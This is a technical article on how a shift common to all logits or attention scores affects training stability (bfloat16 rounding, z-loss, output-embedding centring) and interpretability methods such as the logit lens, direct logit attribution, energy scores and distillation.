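As the earlier example of (1002, 1001, 1000) showed, rounding can erase small differences between logits that have a large common shift. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, illustrate this with an example from earlier work on mixture-of-experts models. Suppose one token has a logit of 128.5 and ten others have logits of 128. The first token's probability is

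1 / (1 + 10e^(−0.5)) ≈ 0.142

Between 128 and 256, bfloat16 represents only whole numbers, so 128.5 rounds to 128. All eleven logits are then equal, and the first token's probability becomes 1/11, or about 0.091. If that token is correct, the loss rises from 1.96 to 2.40. Without the shift of 128, the logits would be 0.5 and ten zeros, which bfloat16 represents exactly.

At the size of Pythia-160M's largest logit shifts, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 4 apart. A gap of 4 between two logits makes one token about 55 times as probable as the other, so rounding at that scale can destroy most of the information in a prediction. Calculating and storing the logits in 32-bit precision avoids this.

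Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* that the risk depends on the ratio of the mean logit's size to the standard deviation of the logits. A logit's rounding error grows with its size, but the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. In their training runs, the rounding error as a fraction of the standard deviation grew with this ratio.

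### Z-loss

Z-loss is a penalty on the logarithm of the softmax's denominator:

λ(log Z)², where Z = Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The coefficient λ is usually 10⁻⁴. Google used the penalty to stabilize the training of PaLM, and many later models adopted it.

Adding a to every logit raises log Z by a, so the z-loss penalty becomes λ(log Z + a)². Its derivative with respect to a is 2λ(log Z + a), whereas the derivative of cross-entropy is zero. With λ = 10⁻⁴, the logits (2, 1, 0) have a log Z of about 2.41 and a penalty of 0.0006. The logits (102, 101, 100) give the same probabilities, but their penalty is 1.05.

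Z-loss is zero when log Z = 0, meaning the logits equal the log-probabilities. A last layer without a bias usually can't meet this condition exactly for every input, so z-loss may compete with cross-entropy.

Z-loss also doesn't centre the logits. When log Z is zero, the mean logit is at most −log V, where V is the size of the vocabulary. For GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, this is about −10.8. (Kim's version subtracts log V from log Z before squaring, so there is no penalty when every logit is zero.) A single very negative logit hardly affects Z, so the penalty does little to prevent a logit from becoming very negative.

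Kim compared z-loss and centring by training GPT-2 for another 4,800 steps. The perplexities were nearly the same: 21.05 with neither, 21.07 with z-loss, 21.04 with a centred unembedding matrix and 21.04 with both. In a test with a z-loss coefficient of 10⁻³, the 99th percentile of the gradient norm before clipping was 5.6 without z-loss, 47.8 with it and 5.7 with z-loss on centred logits. A strong penalty on uncentred logits can therefore cause rare, very large gradients.

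Centring alone gave a slightly worse perplexity in that test, 22.05 compared with 21.90. Centring doesn't change the cross-entropy or its gradient in exact arithmetic, so the difference must come from rounding or from variation between runs.

Centring can also strengthen the effect of z-loss on the rest of the network. The gradient that z-loss sends to the hidden state is proportional to Wᵀp, where W is the unembedding matrix and p is the vector of probabilities. Kim measured the ratio |Wᵀp|/|p| before and after centring, and reported these 99th percentiles:

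| Model | Before centring | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 33.5 | 19.2 |
| Pythia-160M | 61.4 | 6.4 |
| GPT-2 Large | 8.4 | 8.9 |
| Pythia-410M | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| Pythia-1B | 2.7 | 4.4 |

Centring subtracts the average row w̄ from Wᵀp, which makes the vector shorter only if the two point in similar enough directions. The three models in which the ratio rose already had small mean logits, so they had little to gain from centring. In GPT-2 Large, centring also raised the z-loss penalty from 0.0007 to 0.0057, because the shift it removed had been cancelling part of the difference between log Z and log V.

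### Output embedding centring

Stollenwerk and colleagues propose centring the unembedding matrix throughout training. Their main method subtracts the average row w̄ from every row after each optimizer step, which keeps the mean logit at zero. A softer version adds the penalty λ|w̄|² to the loss.

They compared these methods with weight decay, z-loss and soft-capping, which bounds the logits and so breaks the shift symmetry. They trained models of five sizes, from 16 million to 221 million parameters, at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. High learning rates can cause the same instabilities in small models that appear in large models at ordinary rates.

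The score for each method is its average excess loss over the seven learning rates, relative to its loss at the best rate. If a run ends with a higher loss than the untrained model had, the score uses the untrained model's loss instead. Lower scores mean that training is less sensitive to the learning rate. For models without weight tying, the scores were as follows:

| Parameters | No remedy | Weight decay | Z-loss | Soft-capping | Penalty on w̄ | Centring |
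|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 0.306 | 0.211 | 0.054 | 0.032 | 0.031 | 0.028 |
| 29 million | 0.391 | 0.381 | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.027 | 0.029 |
| 57 million | 0.508 | 0.102 | 0.235 | 0.035 | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| 109 million | 0.344 | 0.231 | 0.118 | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.051 |
| 221 million | 0.412 | 0.253 | 0.109 | 0.073 | 0.056 | 0.061 |

Stollenwerk and colleagues rank soft-capping and the two kinds of centring joint first, followed by z-loss, then weight decay, then no remedy. They found the same ranking with weight tying. Because divergence is partly random, they advise against reading much into small differences.

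Some of z-loss's disadvantage came from its usual coefficient of 10⁻⁴. Raising the coefficient to 0.1 improved its score at four of the five sizes. Its scores then ranged from 0.032 to 0.101, much closer to centring's 0.028 to 0.061. But a coefficient of 100 made training diverge badly. The penalty on w̄ was easier to tune because it worked well at every coefficient tested from 10⁻⁴ to 100.

Weight decay probably did poorly because it removed drift too slowly. It multiplied the weights by 0.9999 at each step, so drift could build up over about 10,000 steps before decay removed most of it. Centring removed the drift at every step and added less than 1% to the training time.

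In an untied model, subtracting w̄ changes neither the probabilities nor any gradient, so Adam would take the same steps with or without it. The centred and uncentred models would therefore have had identical losses at every learning rate in exact arithmetic, and the large gap between their scores must come from finite precision.

### Precision and delayed loss spikes

Chen and colleagues tested the role of precision by changing it only in the last layer. They used AdamW without weight decay to train models with 28 million parameters on 16 billion tokens, about 28 times the amount usually considered optimal for that size. Some runs appeared healthy for most of training, but then their loss rose and never recovered. The researchers call these failures "time-bomb spikes".

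In the usual mixed-precision setting, the computer stores the weights in 32-bit precision and converts them to bfloat16 for the calculation. A second setting also stored the last layer's weights and optimizer averages in bfloat16. The number of failed runs out of five depended on both the setting and the peak learning rate:

| Peak learning rate | Mixed precision | Last layer entirely in bfloat16 |
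|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.03 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 5 |

None of the five runs at a learning rate of 0.1 failed when the last layer was entirely in 32-bit precision. The logits still grew large in those runs, so their growth was not enough to cause a failure without rounding errors.

The researchers measured the rounding errors by recalculating the logits in 32-bit precision from the same hidden states. In the runs that failed, the error grew by orders of magnitude before the loss rose. Centring, z-loss and using gradient descent with momentum instead of AdamW in the last layer all kept the error small and prevented the failures at mixed precision. Centring and z-loss also take much less time than 32-bit arithmetic, which is slow for such a large matrix.

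The momentum coefficient may explain why gradient descent did better here than in the Coupled Adam experiments, which used 0.9. Chen and colleagues used 0.99, which multiplies the effect of a steady gradient by 100 instead of 10. In a model with 404 million parameters trained at a peak learning rate of 0.1, this lowered the final loss from 3.335 to 3.186. However, when the last layer was entirely in bfloat16, gradient descent prevented the failures but reached a noticeably higher loss than centring or z-loss.

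The common shift does not explain every spike. Chen and colleagues also trained models without learned gains in their RMSNorm layers, which made sudden spikes more common. At a peak learning rate of 0.3, one such model with 162 million parameters ended with a loss of 10.8 under AdamW, 7.5 with z-loss, 6.0 with centring and 3.7 with gradient descent in the last layer. Centring keeps the mean logit at zero, so the failure with centring must have had another cause.

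These experiments deliberately used higher learning rates than normal, and the largest model had 1.4 billion parameters. At that size, training loss was lowest with gradient descent in the last layer and Muon in the rest of the network, but each combination was run only once. Chen and colleagues caution that spikes in larger models at ordinary learning rates may behave differently.

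## Reading output logits

Researchers who study how a model arrives at a prediction often work with logits because each logit, unlike a probability, is a sum of contributions from the model's components. But part of that sum may be a shift common to all the logits, which the softmax discards. The mean logit can therefore reach the hundreds without affecting the model's predictions.

### The logit lens

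The logit lens, which dates from 2020, shows what a language model would predict if it stopped after an intermediate layer. It takes the residual stream h_ℓ after layer ℓ and applies the model's final normalization, unembedding matrix W and softmax:

p^(ℓ) = softmax(W · Norm(h_ℓ))

The logit lens can apply the unembedding to an intermediate state because every layer adds to the same vector, so the state has the right number of entries. In GPT-2 small, the lens gives 13 predictions at each position, one from the embeddings and one after each of the 12 layers.

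Adding the same constant to every logit at a layer does not change the tokens' probabilities or ranking at that layer, but it can mislead someone who follows a token's raw logit across layers. Suppose the lens gives logits of (2, 1, 0) after one layer and (7, 7, 7) after the next. The first token's logit rises from 2 to 7, while its probability falls from 0.665 to 0.333.

The lens can also fail because earlier layers represent information differently from the last one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the lens gave implausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and proposed training a small correction for each layer. In 2026, Transformer Circuits Thread's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced another correction, the Jacobian lens. Both address the mismatch between layers, which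 is separate from the common shift.

Dar, Geva and colleagues (*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, 2022) apply the same idea to weights. They multiply a vector of weights by the embedding matrix and list the tokens with the largest results. When they did this with the changes that fine-tuning on film reviews had made to GPT-2's weights, the lists contained words that characterize sentiment. Adding the same constant to every token's score changes the scores but not the order of the list.

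### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution splits one logit into the contributions of layers, attention heads or neurons. Let c₁, c₂ and so on be the vectors that the components add to the residual stream, so that the final state is their sum. With the final LayerNorm's standard deviation σ fixed at its value for this prediction, the logit of token t is

z_t = Σₖ cₖ · d_t + w_t · β, where d_t = P(γ ⊙ w_t)/σ

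Here w_t is the token's row of the unembedding matrix, and P, γ and β are LayerNorm's mean subtraction, gains and biases. The method assigns component k the contribution cₖ · d_t. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives a simpler version of this sum without the normalization.

GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 MLPs and two embeddings, so each logit splits into 158 contributions plus constants from the biases. An MLP's contribution splits further into 3,072 parts, one for each neuron. Each part is the neuron's activation times the dot product of its output weights with d_t.

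Direct attribution counts only what a component itself writes into the final state. If an early head matters because a later head uses its output, direct attribution credits that effect to the later head.

### A large contribution with no effect

Suppose component A adds (5, 5, 5) to the logits of three tokens and component B adds (1, 0, 0). The logits are then (6, 5, 5) and the probabilities are about (0.576, 0.212, 0.212). Raw attribution for the first token gives A a score of 5 and B a score of 1. But with σ fixed, removing A leaves the probabilities unchanged, while removing B makes all three tokens equally probable.

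Other measures give A a score of zero:

| Measure for the first token | Component A | Component B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw logit | 5 | 1 |
| Logit minus the second token's logit | 0 | 1 |
| Logit minus the mean logit (centred logit) | 0 | 0.667 |
| Fall in log-probability if removed | 0 | 0.547 |
| Fall in probability if removed | 0 | 0.243 |

Logit differences and centred logits are still sums over components, so direct attribution needs only a small change to handle them. The vector w_t is replaced with w_t − w_r for a difference from token r, or with w_t − w̄ for a centred logit, where w̄ is the average row.

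Soft-capping is an exception because a common shift before the cap changes the probabilities. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) therefore restores any removed shift before applying the cap. With a cap of 30, component A lowers the first token's probability from 0.576 to 0.568.

### Raw logits and inverted explanations

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) compares methods that score each input token by its contribution to a prediction, and describes a case in which choosing a raw logit reversed the results. One of the methods, AttnLRP, starts with a number at the output and passes it backwards through the network, dividing it among the inputs to each layer, so the input tokens' scores add up to the starting number.

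For GPT-2, the raw logit of the predicted token was around −100, and the scores computed from it had a negative sum in 99.5% of examples. Most of the −100 was an offset that did not affect the prediction, so the scores mainly reflected that offset.

Chen and colleagues tested the scores on 300 sentences by setting the embeddings of input tokens to zero, one after another. If the scores are good, the probability of the predicted token should fall faster when the highest-scoring tokens are zeroed first than when the lowest-scoring ones are. AttnLRP passed this test on 6% of sentences when it started from the raw logit and on 99% when it started from the centred logit. A random ranking passed on 49%.

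The software library that implements AttnLRP already included a warning about GPT-2's negative logits. The damage should depend on the size of the mean logit, so the same mistake would probably do less harm in GPT-2 Large or Pythia-1B, whose mean logits are much closer to zero.

### From logit changes to probability changes

Centring removes the common shift, but it does not always show whether a component makes a token more probable. The log-probability of token t is

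log p_t = z_t − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If each logit changes by a small amount Δzⱼ, the first term changes by Δz_t. The derivative of the second term with respect to zⱼ is pⱼ, so that term changes by about Σⱼ pⱼΔzⱼ. Therefore

Δ log p_t ≈ Δz_t − Σⱼ pⱼΔzⱼ

*Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) proves this formula for changes along any fixed direction. Adding a constant c to every Δzⱼ has no effect, because the probabilities sum to 1. A token becomes more probable only if its logit rises by more than the probability-weighted average rise.

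Centring subtracts an average that weights every token equally. It therefore gives the right first-order answer when all tokens are equally probable, but otherwise it can even have the wrong sign. Suppose four tokens have probabilities (0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01) and a component adds (0.1, 0.2, 0, 0) to their logits. For the first token, the two measures are:

- Centred logit: 0.1 − 0.075 = +0.025
- First-order change in log-probability: 0.1 − 0.147 = −0.047

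The exact change in log-probability is −0.048. The component raises the first token's logit relative to those of the two improbable tokens, but it raises the logit of the token's main rival even more. Chen and colleagues write that a component's centred score measures how much the component raises the token's probability, but this is only approximately true.

Nearly all tokens in a real vocabulary have negligible probability at any given position. Suppose a component lowers the logits of 50,000 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens by 5, and these tokens have a combined probability of one in a million. The centred logit of every other token rises by about 4.97, but its log-probability rises by only about 0.000001. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026) measures how far a model's logits move between consecutive predictions by centring their difference and taking its length. This measure ignores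 shifts common to all logits but, like the centred logits, is sensitive to changes in the logits of improbable tokens.

The formula is less accurate for large changes. When component B adds (1, 0, 0) to three equal logits, the formula gives a change of 0.667 using the probabilities before the change and 0.424 using those after it. The exact change is 0.547. *DeltaTrace* (2026) derives a version that is exact for changes of any size. It replaces each pⱼ with a weight proportional to the logarithmic mean of the token's probabilities before and after the change:

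ℓⱼ = (p′ⱼ − pⱼ) / (log p′ⱼ − log pⱼ)

Dividing these means by their sum gives the weights. For the first token in the example, the weight is 0.453, and 1 − 0.453 = 0.547. The result is linear in the logit changes, so one can divide it exactly among many components. But it requires a baseline prediction, and a different baseline gives different weights.

### Logit differences and the comparison token

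A logit difference requires no average over the vocabulary, because it depends only on the ratio of two tokens' probabilities. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) defines it as a difference of log-probabilities, which gives the same number.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) uses the logit difference to study how GPT-2 small finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the comparison token is "John", the subject. Over 100,000 such sentences, the average logit difference was 3.56, which corresponds to a probability ratio of about 35. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

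To find the heads responsible, the team then replaced each head's direct contribution to the logits with its value on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured the change in the logit difference. Three heads in the tenth and eleventh layers contributed most to the right answer. These "name mover" heads copy a name from earlier in the sentence. In a separate test, the name that each head was copying appeared among its five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This test uses only the ranking of tokens, so adding the same constant to every logit can't affect it.

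Two other heads lowered the logit difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that these "negative name movers" protect the model against large losses when it is wrong. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which traces single logits back through a model, states that its method misses suppressing heads such as these. Measuring the logit difference did reveal them in GPT-2 small, so not every method based on logits misses them.

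The right name was almost always more likely than the wrong one, but its average probability was only 49%. The logit difference compares only the two names. Nanda points out in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* that using it presupposes the model will predict one of them, and that it doesn't show whether "the" is more likely than both. A component that raises both names' logits by 2 would score zero, even though it might be why the model predicts a name at all.

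Choosing a different comparison token can therefore change the ranking of components. Suppose component A adds (2, 2, 0) to the logits of "Mary", "John" and "the", and component B adds (1, 0, 1). A raises the logit of "Mary" relative to "John" by 0 and B raises it by 1, so B ranks higher. Relative to "the", A raises it by 2 and B by 0, so A ranks higher. Both rankings are correct because they measure different logit differences. Ferrando and colleagues describe the same choice in methods that score input tokens, where a contrastive explanation shows why a model predicted one word instead of another.

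If several answers are acceptable, the comparison can be between groups. In one test, GPT-2 small had to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", in which any two-digit number above 32 makes sense. Chen and colleagues compared the average logit of the valid years with that of the invalid ones. This weights likely and unlikely years equally. To follow the total probability Q of a set S of tokens, one can use a formula from *F-GRPO* (2026):

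ΔQ ≈ Σ_{i in S} pᵢΔzᵢ − Q Σⱼ pⱼΔzⱼ

### Preferences that do not depend on the prompt

A measure that ignores common shifts can still include constants that favour one token over another at every prediction. In GPT-2, the bias of the final LayerNorm adds such constants. According to the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, it raises the logit of "John" by 1.30 more than that of "Mary", which makes "John" 3.66 times as probable as "Mary" if everything else is equal. This difference of 1.30 is about a third of the average logit difference in the study of indirect objects.

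The notebook also gives GPT-2 small two versions of a sentence. In the version where Mary gives away a bottle of milk, the logit of "John" is 4.276 higher than that of "Mary". When John gives it away, the logit of "Mary" is higher by 2.738. Half the difference between these margins, 0.77, is a preference for "John" that remains when the roles change. The average of the two margins, 3.51, is the average margin for the right answer. Wang and colleagues chose names at random, so such preferences should largely cancel in their averages.

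Some components also receive high scores whatever the prompt. Chen and colleagues compared name-completion prompts with similar ones in which no name was repeated. Heads in the third to seventh layers that earlier experiments had linked to the task were among the top contributors 30 to 70 percentage points less often when no name was repeated. First-layer components were among the top contributors about as often in both sets. Centring the logits can't remove this background, because it varies between tokens.

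### Log-odds for confident predictions

Log-probabilities become insensitive when a model is nearly certain. If a token has a probability of 0.99, adding 0.1 to its logit raises its log-probability by only about 0.001. The log-odds are more sensitive in this case:

log(p_t/(1 − p_t)) = z_t − log Σ_{j≠t} exp(zⱼ)

A token's log-odds, log(p_t/(1 − p_t)), compare the token with all the others together. To first order, their change equals the change in the token's log-probability divided by 1 − p_t. In the example, the log-odds rise by 0.1. Adding the same constant to every logit also leaves the log-odds unchanged.

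*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) recommends using the log-odds of the correct token to trace predictions to training documents, because the gradient of cross-entropy approaches 0 as that token's probability approaches 1. The gradient of the log-odds with respect to the logits always has a length between 1 and √2.

Each measure compares the token with something different:

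| Measure | Comparison | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | One chosen token | Ignores all other tokens |
| Centred logit | All tokens, weighted equally | Depends mostly on improbable tokens |
| Log-probability | All tokens, weighted by probability | Hardly changes when the token is nearly certain |
| Log-odds | The other tokens, weighted by probability | Can change a lot when the probability hardly does |
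| Probability | All tokens, weighted by probability | Hardly changes for very likely or very unlikely tokens |

### Entropy neurons

All the attribution scores above treat the normalization scale σ as fixed, but some neurons affect predictions mainly by changing σ. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues studied these entropy neurons in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. The neurons have large output weights, but their direct effect on the logits is small and similar for every token.

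An entropy neuron lengthens the residual stream, so the final LayerNorm divides it by a larger number. If an addition at right angles to the stream doubles its length, the contributions already there shrink by half. Ignoring biases, logits of (2, 1, 0) would become (1, 0.5, 0), and the probabilities would change from (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) to about (0.506, 0.307, 0.186). The ranking stays the same, but the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, rises from 0.83 to 1.02.

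Stolfo and colleagues tested this explanation on 25,600 tokens of web text. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average value and measured the change in loss, first with σ free to change and then with σ fixed. For 100 random neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 small, the two results were about the same. For six entropy neurons, fixing σ removed a substantial part of the effect. Changes in σ accounted for about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 small, LLaMA2-7B and Phi-2, but 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma.

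One of these neurons is especially active on repeated text, where GPT-2 small becomes very confident. Preventing its activation from rising above its usual average reduced the entropy by up to 70%. The neuron slightly increases the loss when the model is right but prevents very large losses when it is confidently wrong. Direct logit attribution would miss this role almost entirely. Dar and colleagues leave LayerNorm out of their analysis because it changes only the magnitude of an update, but this neuron's effect depends on that magnitude.

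### Directions the unembedding barely reads

Entropy neurons write in directions that have almost no effect on any logit. GPT-2 small's unembedding matrix has 768 singular values, which measure how strongly different directions in the hidden state affect the logits. The values drop close to zero after about the 755th, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively in the directions with these near-zero values.

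These directions are different from a direction that shifts all the logits equally, and both are different from the all-ones direction in the residual stream. In a model with LayerNorm, the effects are as follows:

| Addition to the residual stream | Direct effect on logits | Effect on σ |
|---|---|---|
| Along the all-ones vector | None | None |
| Along a direction the unembedding barely reads | Almost none | Yes |
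| Along a direction that shifts all logits equally | The same for every token | Yes |
| Along most other directions | Different for each token | Yes |

A component that shifts all the logits equally can therefore still affect the probabilities by changing σ. Component A in the earlier example has no effect only if σ stays fixed.

Some tests can't distinguish directions that leave the logits unchanged from directions that shift them all equally. Stolfo and colleagues looked for neurons whose effects on the logits had a low variance across the vocabulary, and this variance is zero in both cases. They also centred the unembedding matrix before the analysis, which removes any shift common to all the logits.

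The common shift, however, can explain at most one of the near-zero singular values, because subtracting the average row changes the matrix by a matrix of rank one. GPT-2 small has about a dozen, so the original matrix must also barely respond to nearly all of the corresponding directions. Dropout may contribute to these small values. A version of Pythia-160M trained with dropout had smaller singular values than one trained without it, especially among the last ten or so.

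### Energy scores for unfamiliar inputs

Some methods use the absolute level of the logits on purpose. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use it to detect inputs unlike the training data, such as a photograph of a house number given to a classifier of animals and vehicles. Their score, with its sign reversed so that a higher value means a more familiar input, is

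S(x) = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ(x))

For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the energy score separated familiar from unfamiliar images better than the highest probability did. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, about 51% of unfamiliar images were wrongly accepted on average using the highest probability, compared with about 33% using the energy score.

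Cross-entropy does not determine the energy score S(x). Adding a vector a to every row of the output weights changes S(x) by a · h(x) but leaves the loss unchanged. Suppose a familiar input has the hidden state (4, 0) and an unfamiliar one has (0, 1), and the two classes have the weight rows (1, 1) and (0, 0). The logits are (4, 0) and (1, 0), so the scores are 4.02 and 1.31. Adding (−1.25, 0) to both rows changes the familiar input's logits to (−1, −5) and its score to −0.98, while the unfamiliar input's score stays at 1.31. The probabilities do not change, but the energy score now incorrectly ranks the unfamiliar input as more familiar.

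*Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) describes the same shift symmetry in two models trained together on a weighted average of their logits. Adding a constant to all of either model's logits leaves the loss unchanged, so each model's mean logit can drift during training.

### Why energy scores have worked

For n classes, the score splits into a part that depends on the common shift and a part that doesn't:

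S(x) = z̄(x) + log n + KL(u‖p)

Here z̄ is the mean logit, and KL(u‖p) is the KL divergence from the uniform distribution u to the predicted probabilities p. The formula follows from averaging log pⱼ = zⱼ − S(x) over the classes. If the output weights and biases are centred, z̄ is zero, so the score depends only on the probabilities.

Ordinary training of image classifiers tends to centre these parameters. Consider a typical recipe with 39,100 steps of gradient descent, a learning rate that falls from 0.1 to 0 and averages 0.05, momentum of 0.9 and L2 regularization of 5 × 10⁻⁴. The formula for the decay of column sums gives

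exp(−39,100 × 0.05 × 0.0005 / 0.1) ≈ 0.00006

so almost none of the random initial sum remains. The energy score then mainly measures how far the prediction is from uniform. This differs from the highest probability because it also depends on how small the other probabilities are. Predictions of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.9, 0.0999, 0.0001) have the same highest probability, but with centred logits their energy scores are 2.03 and 3.87.

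Training also tends to raise the score on familiar inputs. A small gradient step directly on the logits changes S(x) by an amount proportional to p_y − Σⱼ pⱼ², where y is the correct class. The change is never negative when y is already the most probable class.

This explanation suggests more caution with models trained by Adam, whose mean logits can drift. One could test the explanation by centring the output layer of a trained model and checking whether the energy score still detects unfamiliar inputs as well as before. A drop in detection accuracy would mean that the mean logit carried useful information, although minimising cross-entropy does not directly encourage this.

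The energy score became a standard baseline. Later detectors such as ReAct and ASH modify the hidden activations and then compute an energy score from the resulting logits. OpenOOD v1.5, a 2023 benchmark of such detectors, found that no method was best on every dataset.

### Training the logit level

Grathwohl, Wang and colleagues (2019) give the level of the logits a meaning by training it. In *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model and You Should Treat It Like One*, they use the logits to define a probability density over inputs:

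log p(x) = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ(x)) − log Z

The constant Z makes the density integrate to 1. Training maximizes log p(x) along with the usual log-probability of the correct class. A shift that differs between inputs now changes the density, so the data determine the differences in S(x) between inputs. Adding the same number to every logit on every input still has no effect, because log Z rises by the same amount. An output layer with biases has d + 1 flat directions, of which generally only the common shift of the biases remains.

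Estimating the gradient of log Z requires sampling inputs from the model itself, which is slow, and the researchers acknowledged that training was often unstable. Liu and colleagues' score needs no such sampling and works with an existing classifier, but there isn't the same justification for interpreting its level as a density.

### Distillation on raw logits

Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Ba and Caruana (2014), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, trained students to match the teacher's logits by minimizing the squared error. For student logits z and teacher logits v, this error also splits into two parts:

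|z − v|² = |(z − z̄**1**) − (v − v̄**1**)|² + n(z̄ − v̄)²

The last term penalizes a difference in mean logits, which has no effect on the predictions. If the teacher's logits are (2, 1, 0), a student with logits (12, 11, 10) makes identical predictions but has a squared error of 300. A student with logits (1, 1, 1), which gives every class the same probability, has an error of 2. Subtracting each model's mean logit first reduces the first student's error to 0 and leaves the second's at 2. With GPT-2's vocabulary, a difference of 10 between the mean logits would add about 5 million to the squared error at each prediction.

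Ba and Caruana regarded the logit level as useful information. Logits of (10, 20, 30) and (−10, 0, 10) give the same probabilities, but they argued that the teacher treats the two inputs very differently. The difference could reflect something the teacher learned about the inputs, but it could also come from the average row of the output weights, which one can change without affecting the teacher's predictions or training loss. Comparing students trained on raw and centred logits from the same teacher would show whether the level helps.

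Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) connect the two approaches in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. Their method matches the teacher's probabilities after dividing both models' logits by a temperature T, so it ignores common shifts. At high temperatures, the gradient for each student logit is approximately

(1/(nT²)) [(zᵢ − z̄) − (vᵢ − v̄)]

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" assumes that the teacher's logits and the student's logits each have a mean of zero. At high temperature, this makes the distillation gradient approximately proportional to the gradient of the squared error on raw logits. Without that assumption, it is approximately proportional to the gradient of the squared error on centred logits.

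## Reading attention scores, activations and weights

Attention scores, like logits, pass through a softmax, and LayerNorm discards part of every vector in the residual stream. A raw score, activation or weight can therefore contain a part that doesn't affect the model's output, just as a raw logit can.

### Centring attention scores

An attention score is meaningful only relative to the other scores for the same query. If one query's scores for three tokens are (8, 7, 6) and another's are (2, 0, 0), the first token's score is four times as large for the first query, but its attention weight is only 0.665, compared with 0.787 for the second. In a heat map of raw scores, a row's overall brightness can therefore be unrelated to where the head attends.

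To centre the scores, subtract each query's average over the keys it may attend to. In a causal language model, which hides later tokens, *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) gives this set as positions 1 to i for the query at position i. The centred score is then

s̃ᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ − (1/i) Σ_{r≤i} sᵢᵣ = qᵢ · (kⱼ − k̄ᵢ)

where k̄ᵢ is the average of the first i keys. The average has to leave out hidden positions, where software often stores minus infinity or a huge negative number.

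Lee (2026), in *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention*, calls the centred scores the "energy field" and studies them in several families of language models. In every model tested, the variance of these scores was spread over many key positions.

Subtracting the average key from every key also leaves the attention weights unchanged. *WildCat* (2026) does this before applying its fast approximation to attention. *Kernel-based Interpolatory Methods for Context Compression of Attention Mechanisms* (2026) uses the same invariance and notes that shifting the queries does change the output. With rotary embeddings, subtracting one vector from all the keys leaves the weights unchanged only if done after the rotation, for the same reason that a key bias doesn't cancel in those models.

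### How the causal mask moves the baseline

Under a causal mask, each query has a different set of keys, so the average being subtracted changes with position. Suppose the first token's key has a score of 4 for every query and all other keys have a score of 0:

| Query position | Centred score of the first token | Attention weight of the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.982 |
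| 10 | 3.6 | 0.858 |
| 100 | 3.96 | 0.355 |

The first token's raw score is always 4 higher than every other token's, but at later positions its centred score rises and its attention weight falls. At position 1, the centred score is zero whatever the raw score is, because the mean is taken over that score alone.

A safer way to compare a head's behaviour at two query positions is to use the difference between its scores for two keys that both queries can attend to. The first token is always available as a reference, but many heads use it as an attention sink, so score differences relative to it may mostly reflect the sink.

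### Attributing attention scores to components

Suppose an earlier component adds δ to a query. The score for key j then changes by

δ · kⱼ = δ · k̄ + δ · (kⱼ − k̄)

where k̄ is the average key. The first term is the same for every key, so only the second can change the attention weights. For example, let the keys be (10, 1), (10, 0) and (10, −1). A component that adds (1, 0) to the query raises all three scores by 10 and has no effect. A component that adds (0, 1) changes them by 1, 0 and −1, which moves attention towards the first key. Attribution based on the first key's raw score would give the useless component ten times as much credit.

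*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) splits a later head's query-key matrix into singular vectors, then estimates how much each earlier head changes the later head's score for one pair of tokens. These estimates measure contributions to the raw score, so they can include terms that are constant across keys.

Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, remove the constant by using "relative attention", which compares a token with the average of all the others. For i tokens, comparing scores this way gives i/(i − 1) times the centred score, so constant terms cancel. They use relative attention to look for the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest subspace, without which a head would not have attended to a token.

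If a token's attention weight is above the uniform share of 1/i, its relative attention is positive, because the average of the exponentials is never smaller than the exponential of the average. The converse is false, as it is for output logits. With scores of (5, 3, 0), the second token's score is 0.33 above the mean, but its weight is only about 0.12, well below the uniform share of 1/3.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides attention scores into contributions from individual features and an unexplained remainder. If the remainder is the same for every key, it does not affect the attention pattern, so centring the scores across keys first would give a fairer measure of how much the features explain. The same caution applies to *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which explains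 attention patterns by interactions between features. When a key feature is equally active at every position, its interaction with a query feature adds the same number to all of that query's scores and leaves the attention pattern unchanged.

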